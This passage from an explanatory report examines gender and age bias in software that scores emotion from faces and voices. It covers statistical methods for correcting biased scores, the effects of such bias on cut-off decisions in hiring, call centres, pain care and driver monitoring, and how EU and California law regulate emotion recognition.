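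Boussalis and colleagues checked for gender bias in several ways. Two trained coders, both women, rated a large sample of five-second clips, and 467 people recruited online rated 50 clips each. The researchers compared the size of the software's errors for Merkel and for the men. For anger, the trained coders' ratings gave root mean squared errors between 0.97 and 1.08 on a five-point scale, and the online ratings showed no significant difference. From these and other checks, they conclude that bias in their measures is somewhat random and should not push the results in one direction. But root mean squared error measures only the size of errors, not their direction, so this check can't support that conclusion.

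A researcher could run a better test on the same clips by selecting those in which the coders saw no anger and comparing the software's average anger score for Merkel with its average for each opponent. If the men's scores were already higher by 0.003 to 0.029, their faces at rest would explain the finding. Boussalis and colleagues have published their data and code.

The voice measure avoids this problem by counting how often each candidate's pitch rose at least one standard deviation above that candidate's own average, so a naturally high voice makes no difference. However, it can't detect a candidate who is agitated throughout.

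The study also used the scores to predict how viewers rated the candidates from second to second with a dial. In 2009 and 2013, Merkel's ratings fell when her anger score rose, while her opponent's ratings rose with his. A constant offset can't produce this result, because the researchers estimated separate effects for Merkel and her opponents. Compression can't either, because it changes the size of an effect but not its sign. The result would be wrong if the software scored different expressions as anger in the two faces, for example concentration in Merkel's and anger in Steinbrück's. It is also less consistent than the difference in anger scores, because in 2005 both candidates' anger lowered their ratings, and in 2017 Merkel's anger raised hers.

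### Smiles and frowns in front of a webcam

*A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (McDuff, Kodra and colleagues, 2017) covered far more people, using webcam recordings of 879 women and 983 men in five countries, each watching ten advertisements at home. Software trained on expert-coded faces checked every frame for individual facial movements. The outcome was whether a movement appeared in a video, so the relevant bias is a difference between women and men in how often the software detects movements that aren't there or misses ones that are.

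| Movement | Women's videos | Men's videos | False detections that would explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 26.0% | 19.7% | In 7.8% of women's videos without a smile |
| Inner brow raise | 12.5% | 10.4% | In 2.3% of women's videos without a raise |
| Brow furrow | 19.3% | 22.0% | In 3.3% of men's videos without a furrow |

The last column assumes that women and men actually made the movement equally often and that the software made no other errors. The software could also produce the same effect by missing movements, such as 24% of men's smiles or 12% of women's furrows. Videos average almost 300 frames, so even rare false detections could cause the software to record a furrow in a video that has none.

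McDuff and colleagues checked their software against expert coding of 1,571 other videos and compared agreement for women and men. They used a form of kappa that equals twice the share of matching frames minus one. For brow furrows, kappa was 0.825, so about 9% of frames were wrong, and agreement was almost identical for women and men. For smiles, kappa differed by 0.086 between women and men, so the share of matching frames differed by about 4 percentage points. Agreement on brow furrows could be equal even if most of the errors were false furrows in men and missed furrows in women. Publishing false detections and misses separately for each gender would show whether the errors differed in this way.

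The statistical model also understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for differences between advertisements and countries but not for repeated videos of the same person. Each person had about nine usable videos after exclusions. The smile difference would remain significant even if each person's videos were perfectly correlated. The furrow difference would stop being significant if that correlation were about 0.45. A low resting brow that the software scored as a furrow would produce such a correlation.

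Evidence from other methods also supports the smile finding. McDuff and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which women smiled more, and electrode studies, which don't depend on how a face looks, that recorded stronger activity in women's smiling muscles. Earlier results for the muscle that furrows the brow are inconsistent. The women therefore probably did smile more, but the difference in furrowing is unproven until someone checks whether the software detects furrows in men's faces that aren't there.

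A bias must be larger to create a significant difference in a smaller study, but even a modest bias can determine whether a result is significant. In *Moderation Effect of Emotional Expressivity*, FaceReader gave men lower happiness scores than women when they recalled positive events (t = −4.23) and higher arousal scores when they recalled negative ones (t = 2.79). Judging from the reported tests, there were 86 participants. If about half were women, the differences are roughly 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations. The happiness difference would lose significance if bias accounted for about half a standard deviation of it, while the arousal difference would lose significance at 0.17, which is less than the quarter of a standard deviation in the parliamentary example.

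## Correcting the scores or the comparison

Comparing each speaker with themselves removes a gender offset without human ratings, because any constant the system adds to all of a person's scores cancels out. The other remedies need more data, ranging from an existing audit to a full training set.

### Comparing speakers with themselves

Dietrich, Hayes and O'Brien (2019), in *Pitch Perfect*, took this approach with 74,158 speeches from the US House of Representatives. They measured the average pitch of each speech and converted it to standard deviations above or below the speaker's own average:

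$$z_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij} - \bar{f}_j}{\text{SD}_j}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the pitch of speech $i$ by speaker $j$, and $\bar{f}_j$ and $\text{SD}_j$ are the average and standard deviation of pitch across that speaker's speeches. In an example from the article's supporting information, a speaker averages 216.71 Hz with a standard deviation of 26.35 Hz, so a speech at 250 Hz gets a value of 1.26.

Dietrich and colleagues wanted to know whether members of Congress speak more intensely when they talk about women. A member's usual pitch is irrelevant to that question. In speeches that mentioned women, congresswomen's pitch was 0.09 standard deviations above their baseline and congressmen's was 0.02 above theirs. For the speaker in the example, 0.09 standard deviations is about 2.4 Hz. Oliver Rittmann later found a similar pattern in the German parliament, according to the University of Mannheim's *Hot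 of the press*.

The same calculation can't show whether women are more aroused than men, because it removes real average differences along with the offset. Suppose a woman's true arousal is 0.50 in half of her speeches and 0.60 in the rest, a man's is 0.40 in half of his and 0.50 in the rest, and a system adds 0.03 to all of her scores. Her scores are then 0.53 and 0.63, which are 0.05 below and above her average of 0.58. His scores are also 0.05 below and above his average of 0.45. The calculation therefore removes both the offset of 0.03 and the true difference of 0.10.

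Dividing by each speaker's standard deviation removes differences in range as well. If women really vary their arousal more than men, standardising the scores will hide that difference. The method also assumes that a given rise in arousal moves the scores of women and men by the same number of standard deviations. Dietrich and colleagues cite studies that found few gender differences in how the voice conveys emotion, but a system that responds more strongly to women's voices than to men's could still create a false difference.

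Subtracting a neutral face instead uses a baseline recording in which the person is supposed to express nothing. If they do express nothing, the neutral score consists only of the offset and random error, and subtracting it leaves real differences between women and men intact. But if women tend to hold a slight smile when asked to look neutral, with a true happiness of 0.05, the subtraction makes all their later smiles look 0.05 weaker. The researcher can't detect this from the scores, because a slight smile and an offset of 0.05 raise the neutral score by the same amount. Comparing women's and men's averages after the subtraction therefore depends on the assumption that both groups were equally neutral in the baseline recording.

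A single neutral image also adds its own error to every later score from that person. If the neutral and later scores have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, the error of their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging several neutral images reduces the added error, but it doesn't correct an offset that changes with the strength of the expression, as may happen when a smile deepens the folds in an older face.

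### Subtracting a measured offset

Researchers who have human ratings for some recordings can estimate each group's mean prediction error and subtract it:

$$s_i^{*} = s_i - \widehat{\text{MPE}}_{g(i)}$$

This suits research on groups. An employer who applied different constants to women's and men's scores would face legal limits. For a comparison of averages, the correction amounts to subtracting the estimated gap in mean error, $\hat{G}$, from the observed difference $D$. If the ratings come from a separate set of recordings, the standard error of the result is

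$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_D^2 + \text{SE}_{\hat{G}}^2}$$

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 10,000 speeches by women and 10,000 by men, and the women's average is 0.040 higher with a standard error of 0.002. Licht's audit found a gap of 0.031, and subtracting it leaves 0.009. That gap has a standard error of about 0.017, so the corrected difference does too, and its 95% interval runs from −0.025 to 0.043. A researcher who treated 0.031 as exact would report an interval of 0.005 to 0.013 and wrongly conclude that women are more aroused. Scoring more speeches wouldn't help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the audit. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many rated speakers.

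An offset measured in one setting may also be wrong for another. The table shows what would happen if a researcher used the gaps Licht found for actors to correct the same models' scores in parliament.

| Model | Gap, actors | Gap, parliament | Gap in parliament after subtracting the actors' gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.011 | +0.034 | +0.023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.066 | +0.031 | −0.035 |
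| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | +0.002 | +0.028 | +0.026 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | +0.080 | +0.024 | −0.056 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | +0.049 | −0.039 | −0.088 |

The correction widens the gap for three of the five models and more than doubles it for two of them. Some of this is chance, because the actors' gaps come from only 12 people. But for Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B, the two settings differ by a little over two standard errors, so its offset probably changed.

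The gap can change between samples even when the system treats women and men identically. In the earlier example of a compressed scale, a true difference of 0.05 produced a gap of −0.03. In a second sample with no true difference, the gap is zero, so subtracting −0.03 would make women look 0.03 more aroused than they are. It is therefore safest to estimate an offset from ratings of the recordings under study.

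### Combining many scores with a few ratings

Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses such ratings. The researcher scores everything, has people rate a random sample, and uses the errors in that sample to correct the overall average. With $N$ unrated recordings and $n$ rated ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - y_j)$$

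where $s$ is the system's score and $y$ the human rating. The second term is the mean prediction error in the rated sample. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{s-y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{N}}$$

with $\sigma_{s-y}$ the standard deviation of the errors and $\sigma_s$ that of the scores. In the following invented example, a system scores 10,000 recordings of each gender, and people rate another 200 of each.

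| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.480 | 0.440 | +0.040 |
| Mean prediction error in the rated sample | −0.025 | −0.060 | +0.035 |
| Corrected average | 0.505 | 0.500 | +0.005 |

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% interval for the corrected difference is 0.005 ± 0.020. Using only the 400 ratings, with the standard deviation of 0.123 found in parliament, would give a margin of ± 0.024. Adding the 20,000 scores therefore makes the interval about a sixth narrower.

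A poor scorer can make the interval wider. Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on the parliament data have a standard deviation of about 0.159, which is larger than that of the ratings. With errors that large, the interval in the example would be ± 0.031, and the researcher would do better to ignore the scores.

Later versions avoid this by choosing how much weight to give the scores. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes one for regression coefficients. With a single coefficient, it has the form

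$$\hat{\beta} = \hat{\beta}_{\text{rated}} + m\,(\hat{\gamma}_{\text{all}} - \hat{\gamma}_{\text{rated}})$$

The first term comes from regressing the human ratings on gender in the rated sample. The two $\hat{\gamma}$ terms come from regressing the system's scores on gender, one using all recordings and the other only the rated sample. A constant gender offset raises both by the same amount, so it cancels. The scores have no weight at $m = 0$ and full weight at $m = 1$. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025) also aims to keep poor scores from making the estimate worse.

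Scaling down only the correction leaves some of the system's bias in the result. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a version that multiplies only the correction by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, half of the bias remains.

With the best weight, $n$ ratings combined with a very large number of scores are about as informative as $n/(1-r^2)$ ratings alone, where $r$ is the correlation between scores and ratings. At the highest correlation Licht found for actors, 0.715, 200 ratings combined with the scores would be as informative as about 409 ratings. At the highest correlation in parliament, 0.456, they would be as informative as about 253. No correction method can gain much more from scores with correlations this low.

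### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method for researchers who control which items people label. The researcher first gives every recording a known probability $\pi_i$ of being rated, then draws the sample. Next, a statistical model learns to predict the human rating from the system's score and other variables, such as gender and party. Each recording then gets a corrected value,

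$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

where $\hat{g}_i$ is the predicted rating and $R_i$ is 1 if people rated the recording and 0 otherwise. The researcher uses $\tilde{y}_i$ as the outcome in an ordinary regression. To keep the predictions independent of the ratings they are compared with, the researcher splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted on the others.

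Suppose the predicted rating is 0.50 for a group of similar recordings that people would all rate 0.56, but people rate only one in ten. The unrated recordings keep the value 0.50. Each rated one gets 0.50 + 10 × 0.06 = 1.10, which is off the scale and useless as a score for that recording. But the average over the group is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.56, which matches the human rating.

The estimates approach the correct coefficients as the sample grows, and the intervals have the right coverage, however biased the scores are. Egami and colleagues prove this on the assumption that every probability of being rated, $\pi_i$, is known and above zero. The probabilities can differ, so if women give 2,000 of 10,000 speeches, the researcher can rate 200 of theirs ($\pi$ = 0.10) and 200 of the men's ($\pi$ = 0.025). Leaving out clips because the face is hard to see breaks the assumption, since those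 clips have no chance of being rated, and their scores may have the largest errors. The method also covers only scores used as an outcome, so it would not correct the estimates in a study that uses arousal to predict how voters respond.

In one test, a language model sorted 498 texts into six emotions with 70% accuracy. Estimates of how common each emotion was had an average bias of 2.0 percentage points when based on the model alone, and their 95% intervals contained the correct value only 67% of the time. Adding 100 expert labels cut the bias to 0.1 points and raised coverage to 94%. The typical total error rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2 points, because 100 labels bring sampling error of their own, so the benefit in such a case is a more reliable interval.

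### The test with 75 ratings

Licht applied the method to the parliamentary speeches, using human ratings for 75 of them. Since people had rated all 325 speeches in the regression, he could compare the corrected results with the result from using all the human ratings. The table gives coefficients on the nine-point scale, with the signs of the gender coefficients again reversed to show women minus men.

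| Scorer | Opposition minus government, uncorrected | Corrected | Women minus men, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.046 | 1.225 | +0.244 | +0.254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.949 | 1.118 | +0.243 | +0.221 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.651 | 0.899 | +0.169 | +0.220 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.698 | 1.009 | +0.136 | +0.186 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 0.230 | 0.651 | −0.368 | −0.146 |
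| Human ratings | 1.053 | | −0.066 | |

The correction worked fairly well for the difference between opposition and government. Four of the five estimates moved closer to the human one, and Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B's nearly tripled. Gemini 3 Flash's estimate, which had almost matched the human one, moved further from it.

The gender results are much worse. Four models still score women as more aroused than men, by 0.186 to 0.254 points, while the human ratings are slightly higher for men. Three of those four moved further from the human result after correction. The age coefficients barely changed. For the oldest group, the corrected estimates range from −0.444 to −0.716, compared with −0.341 in the human ratings.

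Chance explains part of this. The theory describes what happens with many ratings, and 75 are few for a regression with about eleven coefficients. The standard error of the gender difference is 0.111 with all 325 ratings and would be about 0.23 with 75. Scores this weakly correlated with the ratings can't reduce that error much, so a single random draw could easily miss the result from all the human ratings by 0.2 points. The corrected constant for Qwen 3 Omni Instruct is another sign of instability. This constant is the predicted arousal of a speaker in all the reference categories, and its value is −1.783 on a scale that starts at 1, with a standard error of 6.970.

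But chance doesn't explain why the standard errors of the corrected gender coefficients are so small. They range from 0.109 to 0.160, almost the same as before the correction, and the smallest is slightly below the 0.111 from rating every speech. Seventy-five ratings and a weak score can't give estimates that precise, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. The corrected estimates from different models also remain up to 0.40 points apart. If Licht used the same 75 ratings for every model, a correction at full strength should have brought them closer together.

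One possible cause is an incorrect sampling probability. Licht describes the 75 speeches as a third of the observations, but they are 23% of the 325 in the regressions. If the calculation used one third, it removed only about 70% of the error left in the predicted ratings. The published tables don't show which figure was used. Repeating the test with many random draws of 150 or 200 ratings each would show how often the intervals contain the result from the full set of human ratings.

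Evidence from text also suggests that 75 labels are too few. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared both methods on four datasets, starting at 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that. On average, design-based supervised learning came closer than prediction-powered inference to the result from labelling everything, but it was less consistent, and on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone. The team couldn't identify the reason. A researcher with a few hundred ratings should run both methods and a regression on the ratings alone, and be wary of a result that appears in only one of them.

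### Bias in the ratings remains

All these corrections move the estimate towards what the raters would have found if they had rated everything, so any gender bias the raters share remains in the result.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial solution for projects in which experts review some of the ordinary labels. The method uses the experts' decisions to correct the ordinary labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automated scores. In simulations with 50,000 items, coders labelled about 10% of the items, and experts reviewed 10% to 25% of those. The intervals kept their intended coverage. When the ordinary labels contained useful information, typical errors were 10–17% smaller than with the experts' labels alone.

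The method assumes that the expert is right. A trained action-unit coder could be the expert for facial movements, but there is no obvious expert for arousal, because even an expert listening to a woman's voice may share the rest of the panel's bias.

### Retraining the system

Retraining could fix the scores at their source, but it needs a large labelled dataset and access to the model. Most published attempts concern emotion categories. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, to recognise seven emotions in English, Japanese and German dialogue. Training normally minimises the average loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The researchers added a penalty for the largest difference in loss between women and men in any language $\ell$:

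$$\text{total loss} = \text{average loss} + \lambda \max_{\ell}\,(L_{\ell,w} - L_{\ell,m})^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the adaptive version, it increases whenever the gap on a separate set of clips exceeds a tolerance. The gender gap in the table is the average difference between women and men on four accuracy measures, in percentage points. F1 is weighted by how common each emotion is.

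| Training | Gap, speech only | F1, speech only | Gap, with transcript | F1, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.51 | 34.9 | 4.44 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.97 | 47.5 | 3.42 | 56.1 |
| Fixed penalty, $\lambda$ = 1 | 3.74 | 32.7 | 2.94 | 47.6 |
| Fixed penalty, $\lambda$ = 10 | 2.47 | 29.7 | 2.52 | 30.9 |
| Adaptive penalty | 4.34 | 51.4 | 3.53 | 57.7 |

The strongest fixed penalty halved the speech-only gap but left the model less accurate than it had been before any fine-tuning. The adaptive penalty raised accuracy and narrowed the gap when the model received only speech. With transcripts added, its gap was no smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning (3.53 against 3.42). The reported results come from a single random seed, so a difference that small means little.

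A model can narrow a gap in accuracy by becoming less accurate for everyone. Random guessing had the smallest gender gap of any method tested in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (Lin, Chou and Lee, 2025).

That study addresses the lack of gender or age labels in many speech datasets. The researchers built badly unbalanced training data from the acted clips in CREMA-D, with 20 clips of one gender for every clip of the other within an emotion. They then inferred groups from the voice in two ways. One used an existing gender detector, which was right for 94.4% of clips. The other sorted voices into 16 clusters by similarity, without using gender. They applied four standard methods, such as giving more weight to clips from rare groups, with the inferred groups in place of real labels.

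Averaged over the four methods, the gender gap in recall fell from 0.278 to 0.185 with the detector and to 0.205 with the clusters. With true gender labels, it would have fallen to 0.162. F1 fell slightly, from 0.651 to 0.631 with the detector and 0.624 with the clusters. The clusters also reduced the recall gap between three age groups by about 13%, but they didn't reduce the differences in how often each age group received a given label. Those differences are more like an offset than the recall gap is, because a model that scores older people's anger too high will also label them angry too often. Checking any of these effects still requires some recordings with known gender and age.

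Rizvi, Seth and Narang (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, tried to remove information about gender, race and age from a face model's encoding of a photograph. One network produces the encoding, a second predicts the person's group from it, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail. For people over 70, average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 62.2% for an earlier method. Accuracy for the less accurately classified gender was 99.5% of that for the other.

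If such an encoding contained no information about gender, every score computed from it would satisfy statistical parity, meaning that the scores would have the same distribution for each gender. This would remove any true difference in expression along with the offset.

### Why equal accuracy is the wrong target

Two groups can have equal loss, as well as equal accuracy, even when one group's scores are consistently higher. Suppose a classifier gives an angry woman a confidence of 0.90 for "angry" and a calm woman 0.20, while an equally angry man gets 0.80 and an equally calm man 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.50, it classifies all four people correctly. The loss is −ln 0.90 for the angry woman and the calm man, and −ln 0.80 for the calm woman and the angry man, so the average is 0.164 for both genders. The penalty in *ERM-MinMaxGAP* would therefore be zero, although women score 0.10 higher than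 men at both levels of anger.

A developer who wants to remove an intensity offset should penalise the signed gap directly, for example by minimising

$$\text{MSE} + \lambda\,(\text{MPE}_w - \text{MPE}_m)^2$$

on continuous ratings. Calculating the penalty separately for weak, medium and strong expressions would also catch a bias that reverses between them. The developer would still have to audit the retrained model with new speakers.

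### Which remedy suits which question

| Research question | Remedy | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do speakers become more aroused when the topic changes? | Compare each speaker with their own average | Several recordings per speaker, no ratings | Scores respond more strongly to one gender's arousal |
| Do women smile more than men during a film? | Subtract each person's neutral face | Neutral recordings of everyone, no ratings | One group was already smiling slightly |
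| Could a known offset explain a published difference? | Subtract the measured gap and widen the interval | An audit from the same setting | The offset differs between the audit and the study |
| Are women more aroused than men in a large archive? | Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of ratings, at least 200 and preferably more | Raters' own gender bias |
| How does arousal vary with gender, age and party together? | Design-based supervised learning | The same, with enough ratings from every group | Unstable estimates, as in the test with 75 ratings |
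| Can a system score new people without a later correction? | Retrain with a penalty on the signed gap | A large rated training set and a separate audit set | The gap returns with new speakers or settings |

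## Using the scores to make decisions about individuals

A small gap in average scores can have a large effect on who gets a job interview or a warning, because such decisions often depend on whether a score exceeds a cut-off. If scores are normally distributed and the cut-off lies $z$ standard deviations above the men's average, the share of women above it is

$$P_w = 1 - \Phi(z - d)$$

Here $d$ is the amount by which the system scores women higher than equally expressive men, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A cut-off that 10% of men exceed has $z$ = 1.28. The parliamentary gap of 0.031 was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If $d$ is 0.25, 15% of women exceed the same cut-off.

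### When a high score helps and when it harms

Suppose an employer uses software to score enthusiasm in video interviews and invites everyone above a cut-off to a second round. 10% of the men and 15% of the women score above it, although both groups are equally enthusiastic. The men's selection rate is about 0.67 times the women's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

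If a call centre scored its agents' anger with the same offset and warned everyone above the cut-off, the women would be at a disadvantage, because they would be one and a half times as likely as the men to get a warning. The system would still pass the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates of favourable outcomes. Here 85% of the women and 90% of the men would avoid a warning, giving a ratio of 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold.

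| Men above the cut-off | Women above the cut-off | Ratio if a high score helps (men's rate / women's) | Ratio if a high score harms (women's rate of avoiding it / men's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 27.7% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 15.1% | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 8.2% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The system fails the 0.8 test more clearly as rewards become rarer, but passes it more easily as punishments become rarer, even though women's relative risk of punishment keeps rising. A vendor that tests only at the median can also report a ratio above 0.8 for a system that fails at the cut-off the employer uses.

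A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove that the scores are biased, since the groups may really differ. In the mock interviews that Booth and colleagues studied, women scored higher than men on hireability by 0.11 standard deviations in the human ratings and 0.37 in the model's. If the scores were normally distributed, a cutoff that selected 10% of men would select 12% of women with the human ratings and 18% with the model's. The ratio of men's selection rate to women's would be 0.83 with the human ratings and 0.55 with the model's.

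Averaging many recordings of the same person makes the scores more reliable but the problem worse, because it reduces the spread of scores without reducing the offset. Suppose scores for single calls have a standard deviation of 0.123, and two calls by the same agent have a correlation of 0.3. Agents' averages over 100 calls then have a standard deviation of only 0.068, so an offset of 0.031 is 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.25. A cut-off that flags 10% of the men then flags 20% of the women.

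### Hiring and call centres

Experts told California's civil rights regulator that employers commonly use automated tools at every stage of hiring, including to analyse interviews (California Civil Rights Council, *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement*, 2024). This doesn't show how many of these tools score emotion. HireVue, a large American video interview company, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

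Use in call centres is better documented. *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes systems that grade calls and tell workers, while they talk, to sound happier or more empathetic. In a letter in the analysis, the California Federation of Labor Unions writes that the insurers MetLife and Humana used such software from Cogito, which now belongs to Verint. The software also gave supervisors a report on which workers had received the most suggestions.

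This kind of ranking works much like a cut-off on each agent's average. Cogito's researchers reported lower accuracy for women in 2019, but that finding was about a research model, not this product. The unions warn that biased training data could lead such tools to wrongly label some speech "aggressive", but they give no figures on how often this happens or to whom.

### Health screening and driver monitoring

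In pain assessment, a single wrongly detected facial movement can change a decision about care. PainChek, an app for people who can't reliably report pain, such as those with dementia, uses a phone camera to check for nine facial movements. A carer answers 33 further questions about the person's voice, behaviour and body. Each sign adds one point, and seven points or more count as pain. If the software mistook a permanent fold in the skin for a movement, a resident with six points would move from "no pain" to "mild pain" and might get unnecessary medication. A missed movement could leave pain untreated.

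This harm is plausible but unmeasured. Lautenbacher and colleagues found more false detections in older faces, but they used a different program, and nobody in their study was over 65.

There is direct evidence of unequal errors in driver monitoring. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* reports a 2026 audit by Catalink, a company in an EU-funded project on ethical AI. Catalink tested five public models and one of its own on about 2,000 images, half of them showing drowsy drivers. It ran each model on the full camera frame and on the cropped face, for a total of 12 configurations. Seven detected drowsiness significantly better in men than in women. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that was not visible in its overall accuracy.

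The decision works the same way for drowsiness, although drowsiness isn't an emotion. If drowsy drivers' scores were normally distributed with equal spread for men and women, these miss rates would mean that the model scored drowsy women about 0.54 standard deviations lower than drowsy men on average. If alert women's scores are also too low, the difference is an offset, and alert women will set off fewer false alarms than alert men. Otherwise, the model is worse at telling drowsy from alert women than drowsy from alert men.

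The audit did not compare age groups, but the models it tested performed significantly worse on glasses wearers in nine configurations, which could put older drivers at a disadvantage. The two models with the best average fairness scores performed close to chance. The audit tested models that anyone can download, not the systems in production cars. New cars in the EU have had to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024, but many of them rely on steering and don't use a camera.

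None of this evidence covers the decisions made using the scores. No one appears to have published data on hiring, warnings, treatment or crashes by gender or age for a product that scores emotion, pain or drowsiness. The documented harms are errors on test images and workers' complaints about surveillance. It is plausible but unproven that a gender or age offset in the scores has led to lost jobs or missed diagnoses.

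### European Union law

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as the face or voice. There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so the enthusiasm score in the example above would be illegal.

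Under the guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its agents' anger but not its customers' anger. The call centre may use the technology to train agents only if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

The Act doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions. Detecting a smile or a raised voice doesn't count as emotion recognition either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A vendor could therefore try to avoid the ban by selling a "smile intensity" score instead of a "happiness" score. But an employer who used the smile score to judge how happy or enthusiastic an applicant was would still be inferring an emotion.

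Emotion recognition outside the ban is "high-risk", so developers will have to examine their data for bias, document accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Since August 2026, though, organisations using emotion recognition have generally had to tell the people exposed to it.

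The Omnibus also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Companies need special permission to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Gender and age aren't in that category, so vendors have little excuse under privacy law for not auditing their scores for gender and age bias.

### California law

California's discrimination rules cover emotion scoring in job interviews, though the state has no general ban on it. Since 1 October 2025, an automated system that harms applicants or employees because of a protected characteristic such as gender may violate state law, and employers must keep the system's data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Age is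 also a protected characteristic for people aged 40 and over.

California's employment discrimination rules explicitly include software that analyses facial expression, word choice or voice in online interviews, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). Foley's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes a warning that analysing an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant in a discrimination case.

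A stricter law for current employees takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text of the bill, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. The ban covers only employees and doesn't mention job applicants. An earlier draft also covered independent contractors. Unlike the EU ban, the final version isn't limited to biometric data, so it could also apply to software that infers mood from an employee's messages.

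The law is unclear about how far it allows emotion scoring for safety. The April draft permitted safety tools only if they didn't infer emotions. The final version drops that condition and says the section doesn't prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". An employer could read this as permission to score drivers' anger, while a regulator could argue that the legislature meant to allow only ordinary cameras and alarms.

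A companion law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. If they rely primarily on one, a person has to corroborate its output, and the employee can ask for a description of the data it used. The corroborating evidence can include supervisors' evaluations and customer reviews, but these may contain the same gender stereotypes as the score, so their agreement with the score doesn't rule out bias.

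### Why employers can't simply adjust the scores

In the United States, an employer probably can't correct a system that scores women 0.031 too high by subtracting 0.031 from every woman's score. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a score used to select applicants probably counts as such a test. Age isn't on that list, but federal law separately forbids treating workers aged 40 or over worse because of their age.

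The adjustment would also be wrong for many of the people it affected. In the recordings of actors, lasting differences between speakers of the same gender had a standard deviation of about 0.052. If individual women's offsets were normally distributed around 0.031 with that spread, 38% would be below 0.0155, less than half the average. Subtracting 0.031 would be right on average but would make these women's scores less accurate.

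Changing the system for everyone avoids treating people differently by gender when a decision is made. For instance, a developer can retrain the system to rely less on absolute pitch, or compare each employee's voice with that employee's own baseline. Neither approach requires the person's gender to compute a score. But using gender labels to train a fairer system raises its own legal questions, and applicants rarely provide a baseline recording. If the offset remains, an employer can stop using the score.

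### The dispute over using the scores at all

Some critics would reject these uses even if the scores had no group bias. *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (India New England News, 2026) reports on a new analysis, led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, that questions whether software can reliably infer feelings from facial movements. When Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019, she summed it up by saying that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time.

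If 50 of 1,000 employees are angry and 30% of those 50 scowl, that makes 15 people. If only 5% of the other employees scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating, that makes about 48. Software that detected scowls perfectly and labeled each one as anger would then be wrong roughly three times out of four. The number of angry employees and the 5% rate are invented, but the result is similar whenever few people are angry and scowls have other causes.

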